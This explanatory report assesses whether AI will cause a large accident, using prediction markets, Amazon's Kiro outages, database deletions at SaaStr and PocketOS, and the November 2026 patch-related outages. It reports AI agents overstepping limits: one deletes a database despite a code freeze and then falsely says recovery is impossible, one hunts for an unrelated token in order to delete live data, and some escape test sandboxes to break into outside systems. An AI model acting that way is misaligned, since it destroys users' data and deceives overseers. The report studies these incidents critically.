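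Goedecke therefore only partly disagrees with Gartner. Both predict an accident, but Goedecke's would happen in an office rather than a power grid. It would probably build up through thousands of separate decisions, which makes it harder to treat as one incident.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) seems to challenge the prediction more directly. It surveyed 272 AI experts in three rounds in late 2025, asking them to rate 24 risks over the next five years. The experts estimated that, if organisations and governments took no new precautions, there would be a 21.5 per cent chance of catastrophic harm from AI with dangerous capabilities and a 21 per cent chance from AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Ordinary malfunction was not among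 the top five risks for severity, which were these two, competition between developers, concentrated power and false information.

But accidents fall partly within those categories. The definition of dangerous capabilities covers mass harm from a failure in the AI system as well as from malicious people, and the entry on competition (16.6 per cent) concerns developers who rush out unsafe and error-prone systems. The experts also rated how severe each risk could be, not which would cause a large loss first. A $5 billion outage could come years before any of these catastrophes without contradicting their ratings.

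Others expect AI to escape its operators' control. In May 2026, traders on the forecasting site Manifold put a 25 per cent chance on such an incident causing more than $100 million in damage that year, in the market *Will there be an AI loss of control incident*. However, the market's rules define loss of control to include a system that operates in ways its developers did not intend. Read literally, this definition covers the PocketOS agent and most other malfunctions, so the estimate is poor evidence for either side.

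The laboratory incidents of 2026 fall between accidents and attacks. AI agents got out of test environments and broke into outside systems. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported that one of them, an OpenAI model, broke into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face. POWER's *Minutes to Exploit—Months to Recover* called the incidents near-misses for infrastructure operators and saw no sign of malicious use, so nobody seems to have wanted the break-ins.

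### What would count as the prediction coming true

The question closest to the large-loss threshold is Manifold's *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses*. Each death counts as $10 million of damage, so 100 deaths would qualify. At the end of October 2025, traders put the chance of a qualifying incident at 25 per cent by the end of 2026, 45 per cent by the end of 2027 and 71 per cent by the end of 2030. These estimates predate the events of 2026. An earlier copy of the question shows that in July 2025 traders' estimates were 34 per cent for 2026 and also 71 per cent for 2030, so they had come to expect an incident later but thought it just as likely by the end of 2030. Only about 70 people had traded on the question.

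To qualify, the incident must be a direct result of what a sufficiently advanced AI model did, and one that would not have happened without it. Traditional software bugs don't count, nor do failures of simple models with a narrow purpose, such as speech recognition. These exclusions remove much of what the prediction is about, because the model in Gartner's grid example might well be too narrow, and a bug in AI-written code can look like any other bug.

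One trader suggested that the event had already happened, if ChatGPT or something similar wrote the CrowdStrike bug. The question's creator, Oleg Eterevsky, replied that he would hesitate to blame AI fully for code that a person had reviewed, edited and submitted. But he gave a clear yes to another trader's hypothetical, in which people failed to check on an AI system although their contract required it. Human review could therefore decide how the question resolves, even when the code and the damage are the same. Manifold's *Thousands of deaths / billions of dollars in damage* has a similar rule, under which the collapse of an AI-designed bridge counts if nobody reviewed the design.

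This is a sensible way to assign blame, but it tests the prediction poorly because forecasters could lose their bets even if the accident they predicted happened. Professional software is usually reviewed by a person, so a bug that AI wrote and a reviewer approved is one of the most likely causes of such an accident.

Metaculus' *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction* uses almost the same threshold. In October 2025 forecasters put the chance at 80 per cent. An older snapshot, with 135 forecasters, had a median of 75 per cent but a mean of 64 per cent, which suggests that a minority thought it quite unlikely. According to *Probability of AI caused disaster*, a comparison on the LessWrong forum, the question requires that the AI system behave unexpectedly and that the disaster not result from human negligence, such as a failure to monitor the system. On that reading,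 Metaculus would exclude the unsupervised system that Eterevsky would clearly count.

The table applies the three sets of conditions to hypothetical accidents that each cause $2 billion in damage. The answers are judgement calls, since none of the rules covers these cases exactly.

| Accident | Gartner's prediction | Manifold's $1 billion question | Metaculus' malfunction question |
|---|---|---|---|
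| A grid's forecasting model wrongly cuts power to a region | Yes, if the blackout is large enough to be national | Probably not, because the model is narrow | Probably yes |
| Payments fail because of AI-written code that an engineer approved | No, because no physical system is involved | Doubtful, because a person reviewed the code | Doubtful, because no AI was running |
| A coding agent deletes a bank's records after staff neglect to supervise it | No, because no physical system is involved | Yes | Probably not, because staff were negligent |

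All three accidents are engineering failures, but none clearly meets all the conditions. A rising price on one of these questions is therefore only loosely connected to the chance that the prediction is right.

Whether harm can accumulate over time also matters. Manifold's $1 billion question requires a single event, which would probably exclude Goedecke's new Robodebt. Another Manifold question counts deaths from self-driving cars that add up to 1,000 over the years, so the cars could qualify as a disaster even if they saved lives by being safer than human drivers.

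The prices can also be unreliable when few people trade. *Probability of AI caused disaster* found one set of Manifold questions that gave a 56 per cent chance of AI killing at least 10,000 people before 2029 and a 55 per cent chance of it killing at least 1,000. The first chance cannot be higher than the second, because any disaster that kills 10,000 people also kills 1,000. Each of those questions had fewer than 15 traders.

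Disagreement over what counts as AI predates these markets. *What could small scale disasters from AI look like*, a LessWrong question from 2021, asked for help wording a forecast about an AI-related event with 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. One reader suggested MCAS, the flight-control software that people blame for the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, and asked how much of it was AI. MCAS followed rules that engineers had written, so most definitions would exclude it. If such simple automation does count, an engineering failure has already caused the first disaster.

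## The reply that AI is incidental to the outages blamed on it

In February and March 2026 the Financial Times reported that Amazon's AI coding tools had contributed to several outages at the company. Amazon replied that people had made the mistakes and that AI was involved only by coincidence. The same reply fits many failures that the press blames on coding agents. In these cases, someone gave a program too much access, no one checked what it was about to do, and an engineer with the same access could have done the same damage by hand. If this fully explains the failures, a disaster of this kind would be an ordinary IT failure that AI had made no more likely.

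### The Kiro outage of December 2025

Kiro is a coding agent that Amazon launched in July 2025 and also sells to customers. In mid-December, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud-computing business, let it change a live system. According to *An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services* (Rosner-Uddin, 2026), a Financial Times report based on four people familiar with the matter, Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the computing resources and settings that a service runs on. The interruption lasted 13 hours.

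AWS employees told the newspaper that the company treated its AI tools as an extension of the person using them and gave the tools that person's permissions. A change like this would normally have needed a second person's approval, but the engineers involved didn't need it.

Amazon said in a published rebuttal that the outage affected only AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending, in one of AWS's 39 geographic regions (the newspaper said it was in mainland China). Amazon also said no customer had contacted it about the outage. It blamed a misconfigured role, a set of permissions that in this case allowed too much, and said the same thing could happen with any developer tool or a manual change.

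Employees also described an earlier outage involving Amazon Q Developer, an older coding assistant. Amazon told the Financial Times that both incidents were user error and that the earlier one had not affected a "customer facing AWS service". In its rebuttal, Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". Both statements could be true if the earlier outage affected only an internal system, but someone who read only the rebuttal might conclude that it never happened.

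The broad permissions explain why AWS carried out the deletion, but they don't show whether anyone agreed to it. Amazon said that, by default, Kiro asks for authorisation before it takes any action, so either the engineer approved the plan or the default was off. A senior AWS employee said engineers had let the AI "resolve an issue without intervention", which suggests that nobody checked the plan. Amazon's case is stronger if somebody did approve it, because engineers often delete and rebuild environments themselves, which is usually harmless in a test system.

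### The retail outages of March 2026

In early March, Amazon's online store went down for nearly six hours. Customers couldn't check out or see prices, and more than 22,000 of them reported trouble to the tracking site Downdetector, according to Fortune (2026). Amazon blamed a faulty software release. Roytburg (2026) reported in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* that the outage was one of four severe incidents in a week.

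Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president at Amazon, called engineers to a meeting about the outages. The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* quoted a briefing note that described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning that each fault affected many systems. According to the note, "Gen-AI assisted changes" were among the factors, and safeguards for some new uses of AI were not yet fully in place.

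Amazon answered that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer had followed bad advice that the tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also denied introducing new approval rules for engineers who use AI. The Financial Times had reported, from the same note, that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior colleague to sign off AI-assisted changes.

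Somebody deleted the reference to generative AI from the document before the meeting. Roytburg cites the Financial Times, which saw both versions, and Fortune reported that CNBC had also seen the original wording. The deletion could have been a correction or an attempt to avoid embarrassment. The draft is decent evidence that people inside Amazon suspected AI-assisted changes, since they were writing for their own engineers. It doesn't show that they had traced any particular outage to AI. It also doesn't identify the incidents, so nobody outside Amazon can compare it with the company's count of one.

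Outages could also have increased for other reasons. Amazon cut about 30,000 corporate jobs between October and January. Several engineers told the Financial Times that their teams were handling more urgent incidents each day as a result, a claim Amazon also disputes.

The wiki incident comes closest to a case in which AI was incidental. The page was out of date, and an engineer who read it directly could also have followed it. But that engineer might have noticed the page's age, which an AI tool's summary can easily leave out.

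### Two deleted databases

The people who lost data in the other two cases published their own accounts, which contain much more detail than Amazon's statements.

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for business-software companies, was building an app with an AI agent from the coding platform Replit. He described what he wanted in ordinary language and the agent wrote the program. According to SaaStr, on the ninth day the agent deleted the live database, which held 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a ban on changes, and had repeated the instruction eleven times in capital letters. The agent ran the destructive commands after its database queries returned no results.

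The agent could delete the live data because Replit used one database for both testing and live data, which SaaStr had not realised. The agent then falsely told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version and that he couldn't restore the data, but he got it back. The Stack pointed out that Replit's introductory documentation described the rollback feature, so he could have checked the agent's claim. Heise online's *Artificial intelligence* reports that the app was only a demonstration and that Lemkin put his loss at around 100 hours of work.

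PocketOS, the rental-software company, was running a real business on its database. On 24 April 2026, an AI agent was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, according to the account its founder, Jer Crane, gave the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent, the coding tool Cursor running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, found that some login details did not match and tried to fix this by deleting a volume, a block of storage at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway.

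The agent had no permission of its own to do this. It searched for an access token, a stored key that lets a program send commands to Railway, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and did not know that it could also delete data. Railway accepted the request without requiring confirmation, and the live database was gone nine seconds later. The deletion also removed the backups that Crane could see, because Railway kept them in the same volume.

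PocketOS restored its data from a three-month-old backup. Customers arrived on Saturday morning to collect cars, and the rental companies had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment records and emails.

The loss looked permanent for more than a day, but Railway had separate backups at another site, and the data later came back. Abdelwahab, who gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says the company recovered everything. Crane says Railway offered no way to restrict what a token could do, while Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed but that the easiest way to create a token on the website gave it access to the whole account.

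When Crane asked the agent to explain itself, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and it listed the safety rules it had broken. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”* advised caution about details from the agent. A language model can write a plausible account of its reasons whether or not the account is true, so Railway's record of the request is better evidence than the agent's explanation.

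### Why the error got through, and why it arose

The reply is right that better access control would have prevented these losses or made them trivial. A second reviewer would probably have stopped Kiro's deletion. Separate databases would have protected SaaStr, and a token that worked only for web addresses would have protected PocketOS. On Railway's forum, a user named sungkhum asked in *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?* whether the company would fix its part of the problem. Another user replied that anyone who did not leave a live key in a random file "should be fine".

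People also make these mistakes without AI. On 13 April 2026, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another Railway customer reported deleting the wrong volume through the same command. *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026) explains that two volumes were in conflict and the customer removed the one that held the live data. The post mentions no AI agent. Railway told the customer that the deletion was permanent. The thread got a single reply from staff, while the PocketOS deletion made international news. The number of news stories about agents deleting databases is therefore very weak evidence of how often agents do it compared with people.

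Large outages can also happen without AI. In *Amazon says software problem was at root of huge Internet outage*, Soper and Gillum (2021) described how an automated program at AWS set off failures that affected Netflix, Disney's parks and robot vacuum cleaners. In October 2025, a 15-hour AWS outage took down ChatGPT and many other services, and Amazon blamed a bug in its automation software, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*.

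But missing review explains only why an error got through, not who or what made it. In the Kiro case, the Financial Times' sources say the agent proposed deleting the live environment. On Reason's account, an accident has several causes, each of them necessary, so "user error" and "AI error" can both be true of one outage, although Amazon's wording presents them as alternatives.

The reply's comparison with "any developer tool" is also too loose. An ordinary deployment script deletes an environment only if someone has written an instruction to delete it, whereas Kiro was given a problem and chose deletion as the solution. The fair comparison is with an engineer, but the PocketOS and Replit cases count against the reply even then. The customer who lost a volume on 13 April had meant to delete a different one. Nobody had asked the PocketOS agent to delete anything, and it searched for a key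 so that it could. Replit's agent violated an instruction it had received eleven times. A person could behave like that, but most employers would consider it more serious than a careless mistake.

Abdelwahab offers reasons to expect more such errors from agents. An agent works from its own interpretation of a task, which can drift, and it is often unreliable at identifying which system is live. It also tends to carry on after a mistake and may make things worse, whereas a person who notices a mistake usually stops and asks for help. These claims are plausible, and Abdelwahab watches agents use his company's platform, but he gives no figures and Railway has an obvious interest in drawing attention to the agent.

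A little arithmetic shows why the known cases can't settle the matter. The expected number of accidents is

N × p × q

where N is the number of changes, p is the share that would do serious damage if carried out, and q is the share of those damaging changes that get past the checks. Suppose engineers make 10,000 changes, one in 1,000 is dangerous, and review stops nine dangerous changes out of ten. That gives 10,000 × 0.001 × 0.1 = 1 accident. If an agent proposes dangerous changes exactly as often but works without review, q rises to 1 and there are ten accidents. If the agent is ten times as error-prone and its work goes through the same review, there are also ten.

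Amazon's argument is about q. Its claim that the same issue could occur with a manual action means only that p is above zero for engineers. Whether p is higher for agents is still an open question. Even if it isn't, AI contributes to accidents when a company gives an agent more freedom than it would give a new employee, or when agents increase N by making more changes.

### What would show that agents err more often

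Amazon told the Financial Times that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. This would carry weight if the company had looked carefully, but neither of its public statements includes counts or describes a comparison.

To make one, a company would have to record how many changes agents and engineers attempted on live systems with the same permissions, and how many would have done damage. Counting outages alone would take far too long. Suppose engineers cause an outage in one change out of 10,000 and agents in two. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, a study would need roughly

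(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.0001 + 0.0002) / (0.0002 − 0.0001)² ≈ 235,000

changes from each group. Dangerous proposals that a reviewer blocks should be much more common than outages. If engineers make them in one change out of 100 and agents in two, the same formula gives about 2,350 changes per group, which a large company could collect quickly.

Amazon seems well placed to do this. It set a target for 80 per cent of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week, and it now requires peer review for access to live systems. Its reviewers must therefore be rejecting some proposals from both groups. The raw numbers could still be misleading, because engineers may give agents the easier jobs or review an agent's work more strictly than a colleague's.

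A fairer test would randomly assign the same repair jobs to agents and engineers in a realistic copy of a live system. The copy could include hazards from the known cases, such as a powerful key in an unrelated file or an instruction not to change anything. Researchers could count how often each group deleted something it hadn't been asked to delete. They would have to repeat the test for new models, since a result for Claude Opus 4.6 might not hold for its successors. Studies of defects in AI-written code can't replace this test, because all four cases concern what an agent did or advised while running.

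### The size of the losses, and the safeguards

None of these incidents came near the threshold for a large loss, and nobody seems to have been hurt. The Cost Explorer outage went almost unnoticed, and SaaStr and PocketOS recovered their data. In another case Crane mentions, an agent deleted a website's content system, which cost $57,000. About 17,500 losses of that size would add up to $1 billion.

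The six-hour retail outage was probably the most expensive, but Amazon has not said whether it was the incident that involved an AI tool. The outage probably cost Amazon less than $1 billion in sales, because losing that much in six hours would imply sales of about $1.46 trillion a year, well above its total revenue. Many shoppers presumably came back later, which would make the loss smaller still.

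The small losses are only mildly reassuring, because they depended on what the agents had access to. Kiro's outage lasted almost as long as the AWS outage of October 2025 but did a tiny fraction of the damage, because it affected spending charts, which few customers need urgently. The same decision by an agent with control of a core AWS service could have done great damage.

Most of the safeguards that followed would also work against human mistakes, which supports the reply. Amazon added staff training and mandatory peer review. It also announced a 90-day "code safety reset" covering 335 critical retail systems, with two reviews for each change, according to NDTV, which cited a Business Insider report on internal documents. If the two-review requirement applies to everyone, it is consistent with Amazon's denial of special rules for AI users.

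Replit separated test databases from live ones, kept the agent out of the live ones by default, and added a mode in which the agent can only plan. SaaStr welcomed this but said users still couldn't enforce a true code freeze. Railway now waits 48 hours before it carries out any deletion. Deletions through its website already had this delay in April, but the command that the agent and the earlier customer used did not.

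Crane wants confirmations that an agent can't complete by itself, such as a text message to a person's phone. He also argues that written instructions to a model can't be the only protection. His experience and Lemkin's both support this, since each had told his agent not to do what it then did, and nothing outside the model enforced the rule.

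## The view that AI causes outages indirectly, through rushed patches

On a third view, AI can cause outages by leading organisations to rush patches, even if it writes no faulty code and never interacts with a live system. Language models find vulnerabilities much faster than people did, and attackers have similar models or may soon get them. To fix the flaws before attackers exploit them, organisations install more patches at once and test each one less, which sometimes breaks working systems.

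This explanation spread in November 2026, when email, air travel and banking in the United States all had large failures within a week. Nikesh Arora, head of the security company Palo Alto Networks, called some of the outages "a consequence of a deluge of patches", according to Forlini (2026) in *'A failure of implementation'*. If he is right about a particular outage, investigators should find that somebody had recently installed a security patch in a hurry.

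### More patches, less testing

The number of patches has grown. By 19 November, Microsoft had fixed more than 1,200 vulnerabilities that month, nearly 20 times as many as in November 2025, according to the security company Qualys (Khaleej Times, *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages*, 2026). Bank of America disclosed in October that it had hired 1,000 contractors, in addition to 3,000 of its own staff, to patch flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model had exposed.

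At this volume, failures should become more common even if engineers test every fix as carefully as before. Suppose each fix independently has a chance r of causing an outage. The chance that at least one of n fixes does so is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ.

If r is 1 in 10,000, then 60 fixes give a 0.6 per cent chance of an outage and 1,200 fixes give about 11 per cent. If haste also doubles r, the chance rises to 21 per cent. (One update often fixes many flaws, so a count of vulnerabilities overstates the number of separate changes.)

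The evidence that engineers now test less is mostly testimony. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini that staff don't always have time to test every update fully. Yuval Itzchakov, a co-founder of the security firm A Security, said that emergency patches go into core infrastructure within hours, often without the full round of tests. These patches also change kernels and network components, on which everything else depends. Amit Shah, who runs InstaLILY AI, thinks the approval step is weak because the person approving a patch sees a recommendation but not the systems the patch will affect. These claims are plausible, but none of these people named a patch that had caused one of the November outages, and Arora, Itzchakov and Shah all work for companies that sell security or AI products.

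### Microsoft 365, 12–13 November

Most users of Exchange Online, Microsoft's business email service, could not open their mailboxes for almost a day. The outage lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes, from 16:20 UTC on 12 November to 16:10 UTC the next day, according to IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026).

The failure began in Microsoft's networking gateway, a fleet of servers that handles users' connections to many Microsoft 365 services. In July, Microsoft had started installing a fix for an earlier problem on these servers. According to the company's preliminary report, quoted in Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage*, Microsoft rolled out the fix worldwide over several weeks, and it then ran for more than three months without trouble.

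The fix contained a latent defect that caused lock contention under certain loads. A lock lets one task at a time use a shared resource while others wait. If too many tasks wait for the same lock, they can use up the server's processor time and memory until the server stops responding. The defect was worse on newer machines, presumably because their extra processor cores let more tasks compete at once. Microsoft's load tests had missed the defect because they used older machines with fewer cores and a different pattern of traffic.

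At 01:07 UTC on 12 November, after a problem, Microsoft's chat and meeting service Teams moved its traffic from another gateway to this one. Such a move, called a failover, is a normal way to keep a service running. But an unrelated problem the day before had taken nearly 14 per cent of this gateway's capacity out of service, so each remaining server was already carrying about 16 per cent more traffic (1 ÷ 0.86 ≈ 1.16) before the Teams traffic arrived. ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) reports that Charles Lamanna, a Microsoft executive vice-president, said the gateway had enough spare capacity to cope with the missing servers alone. The gateway failed about 15 hours after the failover, at the busiest time of the American day.

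The failure then cascaded. Whenever a server stopped responding, Microsoft's traffic system sent its users to servers that still worked, and the extra load made those more likely to hit the same defect. In less than two hours, more than 80 per cent of the gateway's servers were unresponsive. If all the traffic had gone to the last 20 per cent, each of them would have received five times its usual share. (El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026), which describes the final report, gives the 80 per cent figure for North America only.)

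Microsoft divides the gateway into thousands of units, and barriers between them should have contained the damage. According to iTnews' *Microsoft says three-month-old bug behind global M365 outage*, the barriers failed because of "a separate issue", which Lamanna did not describe.

Recovery was slow partly because the defect came from a change made several months earlier, which Microsoft's usual tools could not quickly reverse. Engineers had to write an update that restored the previous code, then take servers out of service in groups, restart them, install the update and restart them again before putting them back. Servers that returned early failed again under the waiting traffic. Mail servers outside Microsoft made this worse by resending undelivered messages, according to Outlook India's *Microsoft Fixes Global Outage After Over 24 Hours*. Teams and several other services recovered sooner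 because they could be moved off the faulty gateway, but Exchange Online could not, according to Rediff's *Why Microsoft took so long to recover from massive outage*.

Microsoft first blamed heavy traffic, then found that traffic had not risen. Next it blamed an upgrade to network capacity, and it named the July fix only on 16 November. First explanations of an outage therefore deserve some caution, including those that other organisations gave that month.

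Microsoft said the outage was "not related to cyber or AI", and El Cronista reports that the final report also ruled out the use of AI tools. The July fix does not look like a rushed patch either, since Microsoft released it in stages. Information Age calls it a fix for a previous issue but does not say whether that issue was a vulnerability. Even if it was, more testing time would probably not have helped, because another month of tests on the same old machines would have missed the defect again.

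Most of Microsoft's planned remedies are meant to limit how far failures spread. Windows Central's *Microsoft reveals how a hidden software defect spiraled* (2026) lists smaller failure zones, separate partitions of gateway capacity and a change in how Teams traffic responds to failures.

### What the Microsoft outage cost

The consultancy Anderson Economic Group estimated the loss at about $7 billion. The figure is for lost productivity, according to the Turkish-language report DonanımHaber's *Microsoft'un küresel kesintisinin faturası ağır oldu*. The consultancy estimated that the outage seriously affected the work of about 26 million people on 12 November and 51 million on 13 November. That is 77 million working days, so the estimate implies an average loss of

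$7,000,000,000 ÷ 77,000,000 ≈ $91

per person per day. This is a few hours' pay in a rich country. It seems possible for somebody who couldn't read email or approve documents, but many people must have done other work and caught up later. Windows Central reports that Microsoft eventually delivered every queued message. Still, the true loss could be a seventh of the estimate and the outage would reach the threshold for a large loss. The rating agency Morningstar DBRS expected insurance claims of only $300 million to $500 million, since policies rarely cover wasted working time.

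Health services had trouble in several countries. Arab News' *England's health service triggers contingency after Microsoft outage* reports that NHS England said its staff had switched to other IT systems or paper records. A union said that staff taking emergency calls could not pass on patients' details in the usual way, although life-threatening cases seemed unaffected. Pharmacists warned of delayed prescriptions. IBTimes Australia reports that hospitals cancelled some operations and that the outage disrupted urgent referrals, including for cancer. A BBC journalist cited by the Greek site Zougla.gr in *Ψηφιακό ντόμινο από το μπλακ άουτ της Microsoft* said some caesarean appointments did not go ahead because electronic calendars had failed. Other British hospitals carried on as normal.

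In Canada, the hospital group Unity Health Toronto declared a "code grey", which signals an infrastructure failure, IBTimes Australia reports. But the group said patient care was unaffected and callers could still reach its clinics by telephone, according to a Canadian Press report in Head Topics' *Toronto hospitals and services recover email access after global Microsoft 365 outage* (2026). Nobody seems to have publicly attributed a death to the outage.

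### The ground stop of 13 November

On 13 November the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs American air traffic control, stopped departures across the country. The stop lasted from about 3:30 p.m. to 8:15 p.m. Eastern time, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA investigates network failure that grounded flights nationwide*, and was the longest since the attacks of September 2001. Radio and radar data had become unreliable at 17 of the 22 regional centres that direct high-altitude traffic. About 3,500 aircraft were in the air, and controllers brought them down safely with the equipment that still worked.

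FAA head Bryan Bedford gave his fullest explanation to a House committee on 1 December, according to WSVN's *FAA leader explains how faulty technology in Arkansas disrupted air traffic*. L3Harris, the contractor that runs the FAA's telecommunications network, was replacing old equipment. Its technicians tried and failed to install a router in El Dorado, Arkansas, on 21 October. On 13 November a technician tried again and had trouble configuring the router, not knowing that the main fibre-optic line had a fault. Bedford said the technician "forced it through", which set off a flood of messages on a backup copper line. The older equipment became unstable when it received about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds.

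In a statement on 30 November, L3Harris instead blamed an incompatibility between two types of router, which a recent change from copper to fibre had made worse, according to WPXI (2026). The company said it had asked the router's manufacturer to change the software. But the manufacturer, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, said it had received no such request, according to Travel Noire (2026). It also says the router did exactly what the installer had configured it to do, according to Head Topics' *FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford Faces Lawmakers Over Historic Ground Stop*.

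These explanations could all be partly right, and in each, some of the blame falls on somebody else. A faulty line in Arkansas can't fully explain the trouble, because a second router, installed in Texas a few weeks earlier, had also misbehaved. Incompatibility can't either, because 68 routers of the same model were already running in the network without trouble. Bedford said the incident had revealed "a dormant vulnerability", meaning a weakness in the network's design, not an opening that an attacker had used.

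In early December, the official finding on the cause was still preliminary. WSB Radio's *FAA chief says 'bad installation' of router led to nationwide ground stop* reports that Bedford told the committee a similar router problem in 2009 had led to safeguards for system changes, and that he doubted they had worked. On 2 December, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy asked for an independent investigation of L3Harris and an audit of the FAA's oversight. He accused the company of failing to hand over network logs, but the company said officials had had access to them since 14 November.

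The cancellation counts differ widely. The FAA counted about 12,462 on 13 November, 9,082 of them at major airlines, according to IBTimes UK's *Did AI Cause the Microsoft Outage or US Flight Groundings?* (2026). The flight-tracking service FlightAware counted 9,132, so it may have left out many smaller operators. Both totals include flights that airlines cancelled for other reasons. Reuters put the three-day total at more than 18,000, and the Wall Street Journal put it at more than 20,000.

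None of these sources gives a cost. Delta's estimate of its losses from the CrowdStrike outage is about $71,000 per cancelled flight. At that rate, the FAA's count for the first day would mean a loss of about $0.9 billion, and the three-day total about $1.3 billion. The ground stop may therefore have caused a large loss too, although a short regional flight presumably costs less to cancel than the average Delta flight.

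Bedford said on 14 November that investigators had found "zero evidence of anything AI-related". The technician was installing a router as part of a long programme to replace copper lines, more than three weeks after the first attempt. He may have been rushing, but nothing in the published accounts suggests that he was fixing a vulnerability.

### JPMorgan Chase and the NSA

The case for the indirect view depends on two failures the following week. On Monday 16 November, JPMorgan Chase, the largest American bank, processed transactions slowly for several hours, and some customers couldn't use their cards. The bank blamed a "software bug in on-premise hardware systems", meaning machines on its own sites, according to The Business Times' *JPMorgan Chase bank reports ‘software bug’ is disrupting transactions*. An FBI official traced the problem to a software release earlier that day, according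 to a Fox Business report cited in Outlook India's *JPMorgan Chase Outage*.

Chase was probably the only bank whose systems failed that day. Forlini writes that Bank of America and Wells Fargo suffered outages too, but Outlook India reports that the other banks said their own systems were working normally or that the failure had not directly affected them. Their customers had trouble mainly with payments to and from Chase.

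The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects government networks, also had an outage on some internal systems. On 17 November it said service temporarily deteriorated during scheduled routine maintenance but its mission-critical capabilities kept running, according to the Indian news agency IANS.

A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner, vice-chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, linked botched patches to both the NSA outage and the "banking outages". Three unnamed sources told The Washington Sun that bank chiefs and the NSA had given Congress this explanation in closed briefings. The Russian-language outlet The Insider relayed the story in *Конгресс США уведомили, что массовые сбои компьютерных систем вызваны попытками устранить уязвимости*. One unnamed congressional official said that organisations were trying to install more fixes at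 once than their systems could handle.

These two reports may not be independent, because Warner's staff could have heard the explanation in the same briefings. Warner himself was more cautious in his public statement, where he named no systems and called his assessment preliminary, though he said the evidence so far pointed to "legitimate efforts to secure our systems".

Others denied that the failures had a common cause. JPMorgan said the incident was isolated and involved only a bug, according to Boston 25 News' *What to know about the online banking delays affecting major US banks*. Jonathan Gould, head of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a banking regulator, also called it isolated. On 18 November Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, told a House committee there was no indication so far that the outages were related. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said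 company patches sometimes caused short-term disruption. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin pointed to old computer systems that might not cope with the extra load of new technology, according to the Russian-language report *Банковские руководители и АНБ представили в Конгрессе объяснение массовых сбоев* (2026).

The official statements contradict the closed briefings less than they seem to, because a bad patch is a software bug and installing patches is often part of routine maintenance. Clayton's remark also fits the indirect view, because two organisations under the same pressure could each install a different bad patch, and investigators would find no technical link between the failures.

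The conflict over haste is harder to resolve. If the NSA's maintenance was routine and scheduled, it is hard to also call it an emergency. Public accounts do not establish whether JPMorgan's 16 November release contained any security fixes. The bank chiefs and the NSA knew more than anyone else about what had happened, so their reported briefing deserves weight. But the explanation also suits them, because a bank looks better if it broke its systems while protecting customers than if it released a careless update.

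The OCC planned to examine the Chase outage in depth. Gould appeared before another House committee in early December, but the exchanges reported in FedScoop's *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate* were about cyberattacks and included no finding on the outage.

### Patching now or testing longer

Steinhauer accepts that patches are breaking things but thinks organisations have to go through this phase. He compares it to closing a bridge to repair a crack, which is disruptive but much better than letting the bridge collapse. He hopes the number of new vulnerabilities will peak and then fall as companies fix the underlying problems.

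Josh Bressers of the security firm VulnCheck told Reuters that 100,000 vulnerabilities had become public in 2026 and that 1,363 were known to have been exploited, which is about 1.4 per cent. This small share doesn't show that patches for the rest could have waited, since some exploitation goes unnoticed and quick patching may have prevented some attacks. It is also impossible to know in advance exactly which flaws attackers will choose.

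An organisation can still compare the two risks. An extra week of testing is worthwhile if

p × B < (f₀ − f₁) × C.

Here p is the chance that an attacker uses this flaw against this organisation during the week, and B is the cost of the breach. The chance that the patch causes an outage is f₀ without the extra testing and f₁ with it, and C is the cost of the outage. Suppose a week of testing cuts the chance of a $10 million outage from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, which makes the testing worth $9,000. If a breach would cost $50 million, the bank should wait to patch only if the chance of an attack that week is below about 1 in 5,600.

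The chance may well be lower than that for an unexploited flaw on an internal machine. If criminals are already using the flaw against other banks, the chance is probably much higher, and the bank should patch at once. AI adds to the pressure to patch quickly because it makes attacks easier to prepare. The danger is real. FedScoop reported that intruders had recently breached the CIA, the FBI and the Treasury's financial-crimes unit, though it didn't connect these breaches to late patches.

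A staged rollout over several hours is also a middle option between releasing a patch to everyone at once and testing it for a week. It leaves most machines exposed for much less time than a week of testing. It would catch a patch that fails quickly, but it would not have caught Microsoft's July defect, which appeared only under an unusual load.

### Which outages fit the view

The NSA outage is the best candidate for a failure caused by rushed patches. Warner's spokesperson named it specifically, and the NSA itself reportedly gave Congress that explanation. JPMorgan's outage is a weaker candidate. It came soon after a software release, which fits the view, but any bad release would produce the same timing. Neither organisation seems to have published a technical account like Microsoft's. Both failures were probably much smaller than the other two, since the NSA kept its main functions running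 and Chase was processing transactions normally by the evening.

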